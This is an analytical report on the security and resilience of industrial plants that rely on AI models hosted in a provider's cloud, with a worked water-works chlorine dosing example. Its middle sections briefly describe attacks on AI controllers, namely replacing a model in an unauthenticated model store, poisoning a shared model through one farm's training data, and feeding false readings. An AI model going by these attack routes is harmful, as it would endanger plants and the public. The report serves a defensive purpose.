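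CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack that entered a plant through a private APN. It surveyed organisations that use such networks and found that letting devices on them connect to each other was common in Poland at the time. It believes similar configurations are widespread in other countries, though it gives no figures.

Its main recommendation is to audit private APNs and turn on client isolation. If devices have to communicate with each other, the owner should assess what would happen if an attacker took over one of them. Plants should treat the private APN as an untrusted network and apply at least the controls they would put on a company's wide-area connection. If they cannot influence or verify its configuration, they should trust it no more than the internet.

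Within the plant, a firewall should allow only listed connections between the mobile gateway and the control network, and staff should watch for unusual traffic. Administration pages and SSH should not be reachable from the mobile network, and no device should keep its default password. CERT Polska also recommends sending the gateway's logs to a central system, which would preserve them if attackers wiped the device. Security tests should include the private APN, which owners may leave out because they consider it internal.

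### The gateway at the water works

Suppose the AI provider puts the gateways of 30 customers, including the water works, in one private APN. The dosing service needs only 30 connections, one from each gateway to the provider's platform. Without client isolation, there are also 435 possible connections between pairs of gateways (30 × 29 ÷ 2), none of which the service uses. Even with a strong password, the water works could be exposed to an intruder who had entered through another customer's gateway and knew a flaw in the gateway model they all use.

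Client isolation would remove the 435 paths, but it would not protect the gateways if an attacker took over the provider's platform, because every gateway has to accept messages from that platform.

The owner should therefore also limit what the gateway can reach inside the plant. On an undivided network, an intruder in the gateway could contact the SCADA server and the engineering workstation and try to stop the PLC, as the attackers did in Poland. If the chlorine pump also stopped and the water went on consuming 0.5 mg/L, the chlorine residual would fall from 1.0 mg/L to zero in about 66 minutes.

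A firewall could let the gateway reach only the PLC, which would protect the workstation. But Modbus reads and writes use the same port, so if the gateway uses Modbus, a rule based only on addresses and ports would still let it write any value to the PLC. To prevent this, the firewall would have to inspect the messages and let the gateway read only the flow, the residual and the dose setpoint, and write only the setpoint. An intruder could still change the setpoint to 2.0 mg/L, and the residual would climb towards 1.5 mg/L, but the intruder could not use the gateway to stop the PLC or rewrite its program.

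The owner also has to know that the gateway exists. CISA (2026) warned on 30 July that the attackers targeting water systems were using mobile modems installed by operators, vendors or integrators, and that the owner's documents and routine scans may not include these modems. The AI provider might have fitted the gateway as part of its service. If nobody told the person who maintains the plant's firewall, the firewall will have no rule for it.

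### What links add at an indoor farm

The heat plant case involved no AI. The most detailed public catalogue of what could go wrong along these links in a plant with AI covers greenhouses and vertical farms. Vakhnovskyi examined a platform that controls temperature, humidity, lighting, irrigation and carbon dioxide at more than 30 commercial sites. Vakhnovskyi divided the system into 25 parts, such as sensors, controllers and cloud services, and identified 123 threats by asking how someone could impersonate each part, tamper with it, hide what they had done, steal information, stop it from working or gain extra authority.

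Many of these risks would exist without AI or a cloud. The farm's air-conditioning equipment uses BACnet/IP, a building-control protocol that requires no authentication for commands, so any device on its network can change the temperature setpoint. Vakhnovskyi estimates that a setting of 40°C would destroy a flowering cannabis crop within four to eight hours. In a farm with no outside connection, an intruder would have to be in the building or already on its network. The edge controller connects the same equipment to the internet, which is why Vakhnovskyi calls it the most critical part of the system.

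The controller has four levels of autonomy, from monitoring up to full optimisation. An unprotected interface on the controller could let someone raise the level, and the model would start making decisions when the operator expected it only to monitor. The permissions the owner agreed to at installation would then no longer show what the model can do.

An attack can spread through the links between farms. If the cloud model store accepts uploads without authentication, an attacker could replace a model once and the platform would distribute it to every farm. An attacker at a single farm could also influence the shared model through that farm's contribution to its training. With perhaps 5 to 30 farms taking part, each has far more influence than one phone would have on a model trained across millions of phones. An attacker could also send false readings over the links, and slow changes in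 those readings could pass for seasonal drift.

Vakhnovskyi rates 47 of the 123 threats as critical and concedes that the scoring is subjective. The total of 123 also depends on how finely one divides the system, so it does not measure how dangerous an indoor farm is. Vakhnovskyi founded the company that makes the platform, the analysis covers no other vendor's system, and a planned review by outside experts was not finished in time for publication. The catalogue is a list of things to check, and the paper does not show that anyone has carried out these attacks on a farm.

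Vakhnovskyi gives useful advice on responding to an attack that arrives over a link, which is to cut the outside connection at the firewall, keep the local control loops running or switch them to manual, and send staff round with handheld instruments. Shutting down the control system would itself endanger the crop, because a greenhouse without climate control can reach lethal temperatures within an hour in summer. At the water works, the same approach would mean disconnecting the mobile gateway while the PLC continues to dose, and testing the chlorine by hand until someone has checked the analyser and the setpoint.

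## What does running the model in a provider's cloud add, compared with running it on site?

If the water works cuts its mobile link to stop an intruder, it also loses the model, which runs on the provider's computers. If the model ran on a server in the plant, the owner could cut the link and keep using the model. But the owner would have to maintain that server, and a neglected server gives intruders another way in.

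Moving the model to a provider's cloud changes who holds the accounts, who can alter the model, and how many plants one theft or mistake can affect. The PLC, the engineering workstation and the vendor's login to that workstation stay where they are.

### Where the model learns and where it runs

Training fits a model to past data. Inference is the everyday use of the trained model to turn new readings into an answer, such as a chlorine dose. Training and inference can happen in different places.

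In a fully cloud-hosted system, such as Jacobs' dosing platform, the provider does both. WaterWorld's *Usalco launches digital solutions division to expand AI-driven water treatment optimization* describes a service that combines cloud-based analysis with advice from Usalco's staff. Operators can test a dose in a simulation, and they make the final decision.

A provider can also train the model in the cloud and send the finished file to the plant, which runs it locally. Ali and colleagues favour this kind of split. They find the cloud most useful for learning, long-range planning and data-heavy work, and think fast, safety-critical loops usually need local control.

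Some plants run the model on site. Pacific Gas and Electric installed eight NVIDIA processors at Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, to run a document search tool from the startup Atomic Canyon. According to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), the tool has no cloud access, so sensitive documents stay on site. It plays no part in running the reactor. The plant still depended on outside training, because Atomic Canyon built the underlying models elsewhere, using a government supercomputer and public documents.

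Owners of some equipment have little choice about where the model runs, because the built-in AI needs the manufacturer's cloud. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to ask where a vendor hosts its models, whether the product can work without a continuous connection, and whether they can switch the AI features off.

Public accounts do not always state whether a model runs on site or in a provider's cloud. Yokogawa (2025) announced that its AI agents were directly controlling a gas treatment unit at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. The company trained them on a simulator, connected them to the plant's existing control system and reported 10% to 15% lower use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs unwanted gases. It did not say whether the agents run on site. WaterWorld's article on RLTune, the product that adjusts chemical doses itself, does not say where that product runs either.

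Owners can also move the supervisory system into the cloud. Industrial Cyber's *UK's NCSC guides migrating SCADA systems to cloud for OT organizations* summarises the guidance NCSC published on this in 2024. A plant might move everything, send only readings to the cloud, let the cloud take over part of the control, or keep a cloud copy as a standby. NCSC does not recommend for or against migration, but it warns that migrating connects a system designed for isolation to the internet.

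Sending only readings to the cloud does not create a path for commands to reach the control system. Water Online's *City Of Mesa Leverages Hybrid-Cloud Architecture To Drive Operational Efficiency*, a vendor's case study, describes a city water department that sends SCADA data through a DMZ to a cloud service, where engineers and consultants can use it.

### Stolen accounts and keys

People log in to a cloud service with a password and, ideally, a second factor. Software usually logs in with an API key, a long secret string that it sends with each request. A gateway cannot approve a login on a phone, so the key is often its only proof of identity. Anyone who copies the key from the gateway or an installer's laptop may be able to use it from anywhere until someone cancels it.

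The gateway at the water works only needs a key to send its own plant's readings and collect that plant's setpoint. If the provider had given all its gateways the same key, anyone who stole it could send the model false readings for every customer. A stolen login to the provider's console would be worse, since the thief could change the model or the setpoints directly.

A cloud login page is usually open to the whole internet unless the provider restricts it, whereas the password to a server inside the plant is useful only to someone who can already reach the plant's network.

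In September 2024 a hacktivist group called Just Evil claimed to have accessed the solar monitoring dashboards of 22 clients of the Lithuanian energy company Ignitis, including two hospitals. The dashboards ran on a cloud platform belonging to Sungrow, a Chinese manufacturer of solar equipment. *SUN:DOWN* (2025), a study of solar power systems by the security company Forescout, cites a report that the group had stolen valid credentials with malware on a customer's computer or phone. Patching the platform faster would not have prevented a login with valid credentials, though requiring a second authentication factor might have.

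CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging an AI system's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. At the water works, the log could then show whether a setpoint of 2.0 mg/L came from the model or from someone at the console.

### Who owns the cloud account

Every cloud account has a root administrator, who can change other users' permissions and delete everything in the account. An integrator (a company that combines several suppliers' products into one system) may open the account in its own name because this is quicker. NCSC warns that if a managed service provider (a company that runs computer systems for others) owns its customers' accounts, an intrusion at the provider is much more likely to affect those customers. A provider that serves several operators of critical infrastructure is also a more attractive target.

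The owner of the water works could hold the root account and give the provider a limited login. An intruder at the provider could still misuse that login, but the owner could cancel it without the provider's help.

SecurityWeek's *UK Government Releases Cloud SCADA Security Guidance* reports that NCSC also points out that a service provider may know the cloud well but have little experience of SCADA. Such a provider could secure the account and still fail to notice that a dose was unreasonable.

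### A bad update

A provider that hosts the model can replace it without visiting the plant, so both corrections and errors reach customers quickly. Ali and colleagues treat cloud-supplied models as safety-relevant software. Engineers should test each version before use, keep a way to return to the previous one and record the changes.

Suppose a retrained model overestimates how much chlorine the water consumes, using 1.0 mg/L instead of the correct 0.5 mg/L. To reach a residual of 1.0 mg/L, it raises the dose to 2.0 mg/L, and the real residual climbs towards 1.5 mg/L. If the provider serves 30 similar plants and updates them together, all 30 overdose.

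If the provider instead updates one plant and waits three hours, about 95% of the rise will appear there before it updates the other 29. Waiting a full day would be better, because it would also catch a model that misbehaves only at night.

When the model runs on site, staff can feed last year's readings to a new version and compare its doses with the old ones before loading it. They should also check the model file's digital signature.

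Software that keeps learning changes after the plant accepts it, whether it runs in the cloud or on site. RLTune adapts as new readings arrive, so the version in use after a month is slightly different from the one the plant accepted. Saving dated copies would at least let the owner return to an earlier version.

### Leaked engineering data

To set up a model, a provider may ask for equipment lists, network diagrams and control logic as well as readings, because these help an engineer understand the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC say such documents have lasting value to attackers. A plant's physical layout is much harder to change than a stolen password.

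With good documentation, the intruders at the Polish heat plant might have found the right port for its motor drives. A cloud service doesn't need a connection into the plant to leak such documentation, so a read-only service can leak it as easily as one that writes setpoints.

Readings can be sensitive too, since they may reveal a site's activity. The agencies warn that a model trained on the readings may retain them in statistical form, so deleting the original data may not be enough. A foreign provider may also have to obey its own government's orders about the data it holds.

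The dosing model at the water works needs the flow, the residual and the current setpoint. The owner could send only those values and show an engineer the drawings on site.

### How one account system can reach a fleet

Solar inverters convert the current from solar panels into the form the grid uses. Many connect to the manufacturer's cloud, where owners monitor and control them through an app or website. Forescout's study did not involve AI, but a cloud dosing service has much the same structure, with one account system controlling access to equipment at many sites.

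Forescout examined products from six leading manufacturers and found 46 flaws in those made by Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. It found nothing significant in the other three manufacturers' products in the limited time available, but cautions that this does not show they are safer.

Growatt's inverters were the easiest to take over, because an attacker could do everything through the cloud. One interface let strangers find out which usernames existed. Others did not check whether the person making a request owned the account, so an attacker could reset other customers' passwords to a known default, log in as them, and change their inverters' settings or switch the inverters off. The commands would come from valid accounts, so securing the inverters themselves would not have helped.

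Attacking Sungrow's inverters took more steps, because an attacker needed serial numbers from the cloud, credentials built into the firmware, and a flaw in the small device that connects the inverter to the internet. A flaw in SMA's web portal let outsiders run their own programs on the cloud platform. Forescout stresses that flaws in a cloud portal do not automatically give an attacker full control of the inverters behind it.

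The grid in continental Europe keeps enough reserve to absorb a sudden imbalance of 3 gigawatts. Forescout cites a calculation that an attacker controlling 4.5 gigawatts could push the grid's frequency below 49 hertz, the point at which operators must start disconnecting customers. Another estimate is that such an attack would take about 536,000 household inverters. Growatt's inverters have a total capacity of about 300 gigawatts worldwide, so 4.5 gigawatts is 1.5% of that capacity, although it is spread over many separate grids.

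These figures are for a possible attack. The number of household inverters is based on typical peak output, so an attacker would need more of them on a cloudy day and could do nothing with them at night. Large solar farms are less likely to use a manufacturer's cloud, because utilities often run them from their own control rooms. Forescout says the affected manufacturers have since fixed the flaws.

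The structure that worried Forescout is spreading to systems with AI. In *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Robert M. Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, reports early deployments of AI agents that make decisions in critical infrastructure, and serious discussion of using them in solar, wind and battery farms. If a vendor's cloud hosts such an agent for many farms, the login to that cloud should have as much protection as a control room.

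### The case for the cloud

A small water works may have a few operators and nobody whose main job is computer security. A provider with 30 such customers can spread the cost of a security team across them. Ali and colleagues note that many local controllers have limited computing power, maintenance and security, while demands on them grow.

Cloud services can also manage logins and passwords centrally. NCSC considers managing them a major problem in OT, where existing equipment often requires many local accounts. The attackers in Poland got into much of their targets' equipment with default logins. A provider can require a second login factor from every staff member and remove a departing technician's access in one place.

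A cloud provider can patch faster because it has only one system to patch. Growatt could correct the missing ownership checks on its own servers and protect every customer at once, whereas Sungrow's faulty communication devices needed new firmware at each site. However, this centralization would also let an attacker reach a whole fleet.

Cloud logs are also harder to destroy from inside a plant than the device logs that the attackers wiped in Poland. If the water works sends every reading to the cloud and receives every setpoint from it, the provider can keep a second record of them that an intruder in the gateway cannot erase.

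A model in the provider's cloud may be better than one run on site. The provider can train it on data from many plants, including some that have already been through a flood or a change of water source. It can also run models that need more hardware than a small utility would buy.

These advantages apply only to the systems the provider runs. The owner still has to secure the gateway and the PLC, and cloud settings can also be wrong or altered. NCSC advises monitoring for unauthorised changes to the cloud's software-defined network, in which administrators change connections through software instead of cables.

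### The case for running it on site

If the model runs on site and no outside link remains, a thief with the provider's passwords cannot send the plant a setpoint, and a mistake in another customer's account cannot affect the pump. The owner can also isolate the plant during an attack without losing the AI. The NCSC advises owners to record, before approving any connection, whether it will make the plant depend on an outside service and so be harder to isolate.

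When the model runs on site, the owner decides when it changes. Staff can keep a version that works, refuse an update during a difficult season and return to the old version if the new one performs badly. A fixed version also helps investigators. Lee argues that AI makes it harder to find out why a process failed, and that many organisations already monitor their OT networks poorly. If the plant has saved the model file and its inputs, an engineer can often rerun the model and check whether it produced the bad setpoint.

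Data that never leaves the plant cannot leak from a provider. Pacific Gas and Electric chose on-site hosting for this reason, even though its tool only searches documents. An on-site model can also keep working if its supplier closes or withdraws the service.

### What on-site hosting costs

The owner has to patch the server's operating system, model-serving software and management controller. NCSC warns that a device becomes obsolete in practice if its owner stops updating it, and that current software on an obsolete operating system counts as obsolete too. Obsolete equipment can let even unskilled attackers cause serious incidents.

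The dosing server at the waterworks should be easier to patch than a PLC. If the PLC is programmed to hold the last accepted setpoint, technicians can restart the server while the pump keeps dosing.

An on-site server also needs an administrator. In a small plant this may be one person, who may share the password with colleagues or leave without handing it over. The supplier may offer to administer the server remotely, but a permanent supplier login restores the outside link that on-site hosting was meant to remove. Strangers may also be able to reach a server the plant owns, as many Ollama servers are exposed to the internet.

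A model can also become less accurate when conditions change. Suppose the water works starts drawing on a river whose water consumes 0.8 mg/L of chlorine. A model that predicts consumption only from past seasons might keep the dose at 1.5 mg/L, and the residual would fall from 1.0 towards 0.7 mg/L. A model that adjusts its predictions using the analyser's readings would raise the dose. A provider that monitors many plants may notice such an error sooner than an owner who never compares the model's predictions with the measurements.

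### Which is safer for the water works

The comparison depends partly on whose risk matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 plants can either share a provider's platform, which an intruder has a 1% chance of taking over each year, or host their own servers, each with a 3% chance. Cloud hosting cuts each owner's yearly risk from this source from 3% to 1%, and the expected number of plants affected from 0.9 a year to 0.3. But a takeover of the platform would affect all 30 plants at once.

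But the cloud's expected loss of 0.3 plants comes from a 1% chance of losing all 30 together. Separate servers would almost never fail on the same day unless they shared a flaw or a supplier's login. The owner of one water works might reasonably choose the cloud, while a regional authority that would have to help 30 towns at once might prefer separate servers despite their higher risk.

Hosting also changes the list of exposure points at the water works.

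| Exposure point | Cloud model sets the dose | Cloud training, model runs on site | Everything on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway's mobile link | Readings out, setpoints in | Readings out | Removed |
| Cloud interface that accepts readings | Feeds the live model | Feeds training only | Removed |
| Cloud interface that issues setpoints | Controls the dose | Removed | Removed |
| Cloud console | Can change the live model | Can change the next model file | Removed |
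| Gateway's administration page | Can alter readings and setpoints | Can alter training data | Removed |
| Login to the engineering workstation | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Administration of the model server | Provider's job | Owner's job | Owner's job |

The middle arrangement works only if the owner removes the gateway's permission to write to the PLC. Otherwise, an intruder in the gateway could still change the dose, even though the model no longer uses that route.

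The dosing model has few inputs and one output, and the chlorine residual takes hours to settle after a change, so the model would probably need only a modest industrial computer, unlike the document search tool at Diablo Canyon. If the water works has someone who can maintain that computer, training the model in the cloud and running it on site is the safer way to let the AI set the dose. A few times a year, staff would test a new model file on old readings and then load it, and no outside account could change the dose between updates.

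If nobody can maintain an on-site server, running the model in the cloud is safer, provided that the model only advises. The gateway would send readings out, and an operator would read the recommendation and type in the dose. The PLC already adjusts the pump to the flow, so the operator might need to do this only a few times a day. An attacker who took over the provider's account could still recommend a bad dose, but could not apply it unless the operator entered it.

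A cloud model that writes the dose itself needs more protection. The owner should hold the root account, each gateway should have its own limited key, the provider should update one plant before the rest, and the PLC should refuse doses outside a safe range. If the provider cannot support these measures, the owner should not give it write access.

Keeping everything on site makes most sense if the plant's data are especially sensitive or the owner already runs similar servers elsewhere. It would be a poor choice for the water works if the server went unpatched and the supplier kept a permanent login to it, because the plant would then have an outside link without the cloud provider's security team to help protect it.

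## What happens to the plant when the cloud model is slow, down or withdrawn?

If the water works lets a cloud model set the chlorine dose, the dose depends on a service that can fail even without an attack. Most of the AI deployments with write-back in the SANS Institute's 2026 survey on AI threats send their commands through a cloud connection, according to Help Net Security.

Setpoints from the cloud model can arrive late, or an outage can stop them for minutes or hours. The provider can replace the model without telling anyone, so that setpoints keep arriving but a different model calculates them. It can also withdraw the model, with no date for its return.

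### How late a setpoint can be

A late setpoint does harm when the process has changed since the model received its readings. How much delay a plant can tolerate depends on how fast the process changes and how strongly the model reacts.

The tank at the water works is a first-order process. After a change in dose, the residual moves about 63% of the way to its new level in one time constant, T, which is one hour here. Suppose the cloud model uses proportional control, changing the dose by K times the error in the residual. With a gain, K, of 5, the model adds 0.5 mg/L to the dose when the residual is 0.1 mg/L below the target.

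Let x be the distance between the residual and the level where it would settle, and let L be the total delay between a change in the residual and the pump's response. The residual then follows this equation:

T × dx/dt = −x(t) − K × x(t − L)

The last term is the model's correction, which uses a reading taken a time L earlier. The correction can therefore keep adding chlorine after the residual has recovered. If L is long enough, each overshoot causes a larger one in the opposite direction.

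At the boundary between stable and unstable, the residual oscillates with constant amplitude at some frequency ω. Each trip round the loop multiplies the amplitude by K/√(1 + ω²T²). Because the amplitude is constant, this factor must equal 1, so ωT = √(K² − 1).

The timing matters too. The correction normally opposes the error, but if it lags by an extra half cycle (π radians) it reinforces the error. The tank contributes a lag of arctan(ωT) and the delay contributes ωL. Setting their sum equal to π and solving for L gives the longest tolerable delay:

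L = (π − arctan √(K² − 1)) × T / √(K² − 1)

For K = 5, the square root is about 4.90 and its arctangent about 1.37, so L = (3.14 − 1.37)/4.90 × T ≈ 0.36T. That is about 22 minutes for the water works. A process with a time constant of one second, such as the pressure behind a fast pump, could tolerate only 0.36 seconds.

| Gain K | Share of a disturbance that remains | Longest delay, T = 1 hour | Longest delay, T = 1 second |
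|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | No limit | No limit |
| 2 | 1/3 | 73 minutes | 1.2 seconds |
| 5 | 1/6 | 22 minutes | 0.36 seconds |
| 10 | 1/11 | 10 minutes | 0.17 seconds |

A control loop with a gain of 1 or less is stable with any delay, but it corrects at most half of a disturbance. Tighter control requires a higher gain, which shortens the deadline.

The 22 minutes have to cover the whole loop, in which Ali and colleagues count sensing, uploading, queueing, calculating, downloading and moving the equipment. Waiting for the next cycle also uses up time. If the model sends a setpoint every five minutes, the dose in force is on average two and a half minutes old before any other delay. With a total delay of 20 minutes the swings would still die away, but slowly, so a sensible designer would aim for a few minutes.

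An ordinary mobile connection can meet that target, so the dose setpoint can depend on a remote model as long as the plant has a plan for when the connection fails. A loop with a time constant of one second should stay in the PLC, because one late message could use up all the delay the loop can tolerate. For a process with a time constant of one minute, the limit is about 22 seconds, which a good connection meets easily but a congested one might not.

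For the same reason, the PLC rather than the cloud should match the pump to the flow. If the cloud set the pump rate directly and the flow fell from 100 to 80 litres per second, the pump would keep delivering 150 milligrams per second, and the dose would be 1.875 mg/L until the next command arrived.

Delays vary, and a gateway that stores messages while the link is down may release them all at once when it returns. Each setpoint should carry the time the model calculated it, so that the PLC can discard old ones.

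### Forty-two minutes

During an outage, the PLC at the water works receives no new setpoint and keeps the last one, 1.5 mg/L. If the water stays the same, the residual stays at 1.0 mg/L. A plant can run like this for days, and its owner may conclude that outages are harmless.

Suppose instead that a storm washes organic matter into the river just after the link fails, and the water's chlorine consumption jumps from 0.5 to 1.5 mg/L, which is the whole dose. The residual then decays toward zero as e^−t, with t in hours, and falls below 0.5 mg/L after ln 2 hours, or about 42 minutes. If 0.5 mg/L is the lowest residual the works can accept, the fallback controller, the conventional local control that takes over from the AI, has to act within that time.

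A sudden jump is the worst case. If consumption rose steadily to 1.5 mg/L over three hours, the residual would take about 2 hours 25 minutes to reach 0.5 mg/L. An owner who knows how quickly the river can change can set a more realistic deadline than one who assumes either extreme.

The PLC also has to detect the outage. If the model sends a setpoint only when the dose should change, the PLC can't tell an outage from an unchanged dose. The model should send a setpoint every cycle, even if it is the same as the last. Each message should also include a counter that goes up each time, because some gateways repeat the last value from memory when the cloud stops responding. A PLC that checks only for incoming messages would treat the repeated value as a new one.

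With five-minute cycles, the PLC could treat three missed updates as an outage and switch after 15 minutes. By then the residual would have fallen to about 0.78 mg/L, which leaves 27 minutes before it reaches 0.5 mg/L.

### What the controller should do when the link is lost

The PLC can hold the last value, move to a preset safe value, switch to local control or let an operator set the dose. The table shows the results at the water works if the PLC acts after 15 minutes. The safe value is 2.0 mg/L, and the local controller uses the on-site analyser with a gain of 5.

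| Response | Residual if consumption stays at 0.5 mg/L | Residual if consumption jumps to 1.5 mg/L |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | Stays at 1.0 | Below 0.5 after 42 minutes, then towards zero |
| Move to a safe value | Rises towards 1.5 | Falls towards 0.5 but not below it |
| Switch to local control | Stays at 1.0 | Lowest point 0.78, then settles at 0.83 |
| Switch to manual | Stays at 1.0 if the operator leaves the dose alone | Depends on when the operator acts and how often |

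Holding the last value is easy to program and suits short outages. It works badly if the link fails while the model is making a correction, because a dose meant to last ten minutes can then continue for hours.

A safe value is hard to choose for chlorine, because too much and too little both cause trouble. A dose of 2.0 mg/L is enough during the storm, but in ordinary water it would soon push the residual past the 1.2 mg/L alarm limit. Switching off is the right response for many heaters, but stopping the chlorine pump would be worse than doing nothing, because even without a storm the residual would fall below 0.5 mg/L in about 24 minutes.

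Local control gives the best result here. When it takes over, it raises the dose to about 2.6 mg/L, so the pump must be able to deliver 260 mg/s. The residual settles at 0.83 instead of 1.0 because proportional control always leaves part of a disturbance uncorrected, and an operator can remove the rest by adjusting the setpoint. The local controller depends on the analyser, so it needs a safe fallback value in case the analyser fails too.

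Manual control requires someone who knows the process. Suppose an operator arrives 30 minutes after the storm water does and measures a residual of 0.61 mg/L. The operator subtracts this from the dose of 1.5 mg/L, estimates that the water consumes 0.89 mg/L, and raises the dose to 1.89 mg/L to get a residual of 1.0 mg/L. But the tank has not settled, and the true consumption is 1.5 mg/L. Unless the operator tests again and corrects the dose, the residual keeps falling and drops below 0.5 mg/L about 42 minutes later.

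Ali and colleagues also mention packet-based control, in which each message from the remote controller contains a series of future commands. The water works could receive a dose for each of the next 24 hours and follow that schedule during an outage. The schedule would account for predictable changes, such as the daily pattern of demand, but not for a storm the model had not forecast.

When the link returns, the PLC should not switch straight to the model's new setpoint. The model does not have the readings from the outage and may calculate the new setpoint as if its old dose had stayed in use. An operator should check its first recommendations against the current dose before returning control to the model.

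### What cloud outages have done

On 20 October 2025 a fault in the system that manages network addresses for one of Amazon's databases disrupted services in the company's Northern Virginia data centres for about 15 hours. On 29 October a faulty configuration change in Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that directs web traffic to applications, caused more than eight hours of disruption. Neither outage was caused by an attack, and both lasted many times longer than the water works' 42 minutes.

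The best-known effects were on apps, websites, banks and airlines. They are weak evidence either way about industrial control, because a plant that held its last setpoint while conditions were steady would have had nothing to report.

In August 2023, Toyota stopped all 14 of its assembly plants in Japan for about a day because its own servers for processing parts orders had run out of disk space after maintenance. It could not switch to its backup, which ran on the same system and failed in the same way. The robots and controllers still worked, but the plants could not build cars without the ordering system.

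The NCSC asks owners planning a connection whether a business system outage could shut down a physical process. It also advises against making critical functions rely heavily on fragile links. Losing a remote link need not stop a plant, though, as the Polish wind and solar farms kept generating without theirs.

Toyota's experience also suggests checking whether a fallback controller could fail along with the model it replaces. If the water works ran the fallback on the edge gateway, it would lose both when the gateway failed. The fallback program belongs in the PLC, with its own copy of the target residual and no need for a cloud login.

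### A different model behind the same address

Ali and colleagues list "controller-version drift" among the risks of cloud control. A provider may replace a model to fix a fault, to save money, or because a newer one is better on average, and the customer may not notice.

Suppose the link to the water works has a steady total delay of 12 minutes. With a gain of 5, the loop is stable because the delay is below the limit of 22 minutes. The provider then installs a version of the model that reacts twice as strongly. The limit drops to 10 minutes, and the residual begins to swing further with every cycle. The new version might have passed the provider's tests if they used a faster connection.

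The plant's staff would probably look for a fault in the pump or the analyser, because nobody had told them about the change. To avoid this, the owner can require the provider to attach a version number to every setpoint, and program the PLC to switch to local control when the number changes unexpectedly. The plant can also send the same old readings to the model every day and compare the answers. An ordinary predictive model should return identical doses until someone changes it. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so this check works less well on them.

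A contract can fix the version, but only for as long as the provider keeps offering it.

### Withdrawal without notice

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, so the company disabled both models for every customer.

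The government believed that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious but complied with the order. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Indian Express, 2026) describes the order as the first major use of US export controls directly against AI models rather than chips or other hardware.

The withdrawal lasted 19 days. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), Anthropic announced the end of the restrictions on 30 June and said it would begin restoring access the next day. The government had let certain trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 28 June, so how long customers waited depended partly on who they were and where they were located.

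NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the suspension covered both Anthropic's API and partner platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock. A plant whose supplier had built either model into a product could have lost a function without ever dealing with Anthropic.

It is not clear whether this happened to any industrial user. Neither Anthropic nor the reporters at Xinhua, The Indian Express and NDTV Profit named a factory or utility that lost a service. The models had been out for only days, so plants had little time to come to depend on them, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Plants also use large language models mostly in their office layers, so a withdrawal would be more likely to stop a maintenance assistant or a document search than a pump.

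Withdrawal of a model that plants had used for a year would be harder to handle than an outage. Even if the provider offered a similar model, the owner of the water works would have to test it on old readings as a new controller and run the fallback in the meantime. A fallback that copes with a 15-hour outage might not be good enough for 19 days, during which the river could change several times.

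Owners cannot easily predict which models a government might restrict. When Adam Conner wrote *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US administration had not published its framework for advanced models, and he lists which models it covers as an open question. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the publication Transformer criticised the June order for causing uncertainty and disruption for customers already using the models.

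Export controls are unlikely to affect the small predictive model at the water works, but its provider could close, drop the product or lose the one engineer who understands it. When SANS asked industrial security staff what would happen if their main automation vendor disappeared, 10% said they could operate indefinitely and 58% said they would be down within a year.

### Who could run the plant by hand?

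In November 2026 the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, a US industry group, cited a finding that only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), published later by The IT Nerd, credits the figure to SANS.

In SANS's ninth annual survey of industrial security, written by Jason Christopher, 15% of the 696 practitioners surveyed said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without a central SCADA system or its equivalent. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know (Help Net Security, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, 2026).

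The result does not mean that 85% of plants would fail, because the largest group of respondents had no answer, which is a different problem. Respondents also judged their own organisations, and several may have worked for the same one. Claroty, a security company that sponsored the survey, lists the 40% but not the 15% among the main takeaways on its page *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*.

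The question also described a worse situation than an AI outage. It assumed that operators had lost their central control system, but if only the model failed, the water works would keep its SCADA screens, PLC and automatic flow adjustment. Many more plants could probably cope with that. The 15% figure is more relevant to an attack like the one on the Polish heat plant, where operators lost their controllers as well.

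Security chiefs were much more confident than the practitioners. When asked whether their plants would keep running if an attacker took over the whole office network, 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems, 62% expected to manage temporarily by hand, and none expected production to suffer. SANS cautions that this sample was smaller, and the question was also different. Still, only 14% of the security chiefs reported routine technical tests that could support their confidence. An earlier SANS survey, from 2023, found that 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running in a reduced or manual mode. The two results do not show a decline, because having a plan is easier than running on it for 48 hours.

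Owners may also not know where they depend on AI. In Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a survey that two security vendors helped pay for, only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation.

Plants also depend on experienced staff. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk. The loss of manual skills that comes with relying on AI could make this dependence worse.

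The 48-hour threshold is also short compared with some official expectations. Under CI Fortify, US planning guidance summarised in cabreza's *The Difference Between Incident & Catastrophe*, critical infrastructure operators should set a minimum level of service that they could sustain for weeks to months while disconnected from outside networks.

Practice seems to help. Among organisations that test their plans at least once a year and fully include industrial systems in them, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Organisations that test may also have more money and staff, so testing probably does not explain the whole gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* reports that SANS wants the operators who would run manual mode to take part. Only 58% of the leaders' discussion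 exercises require plant managers and frontline staff to attend.

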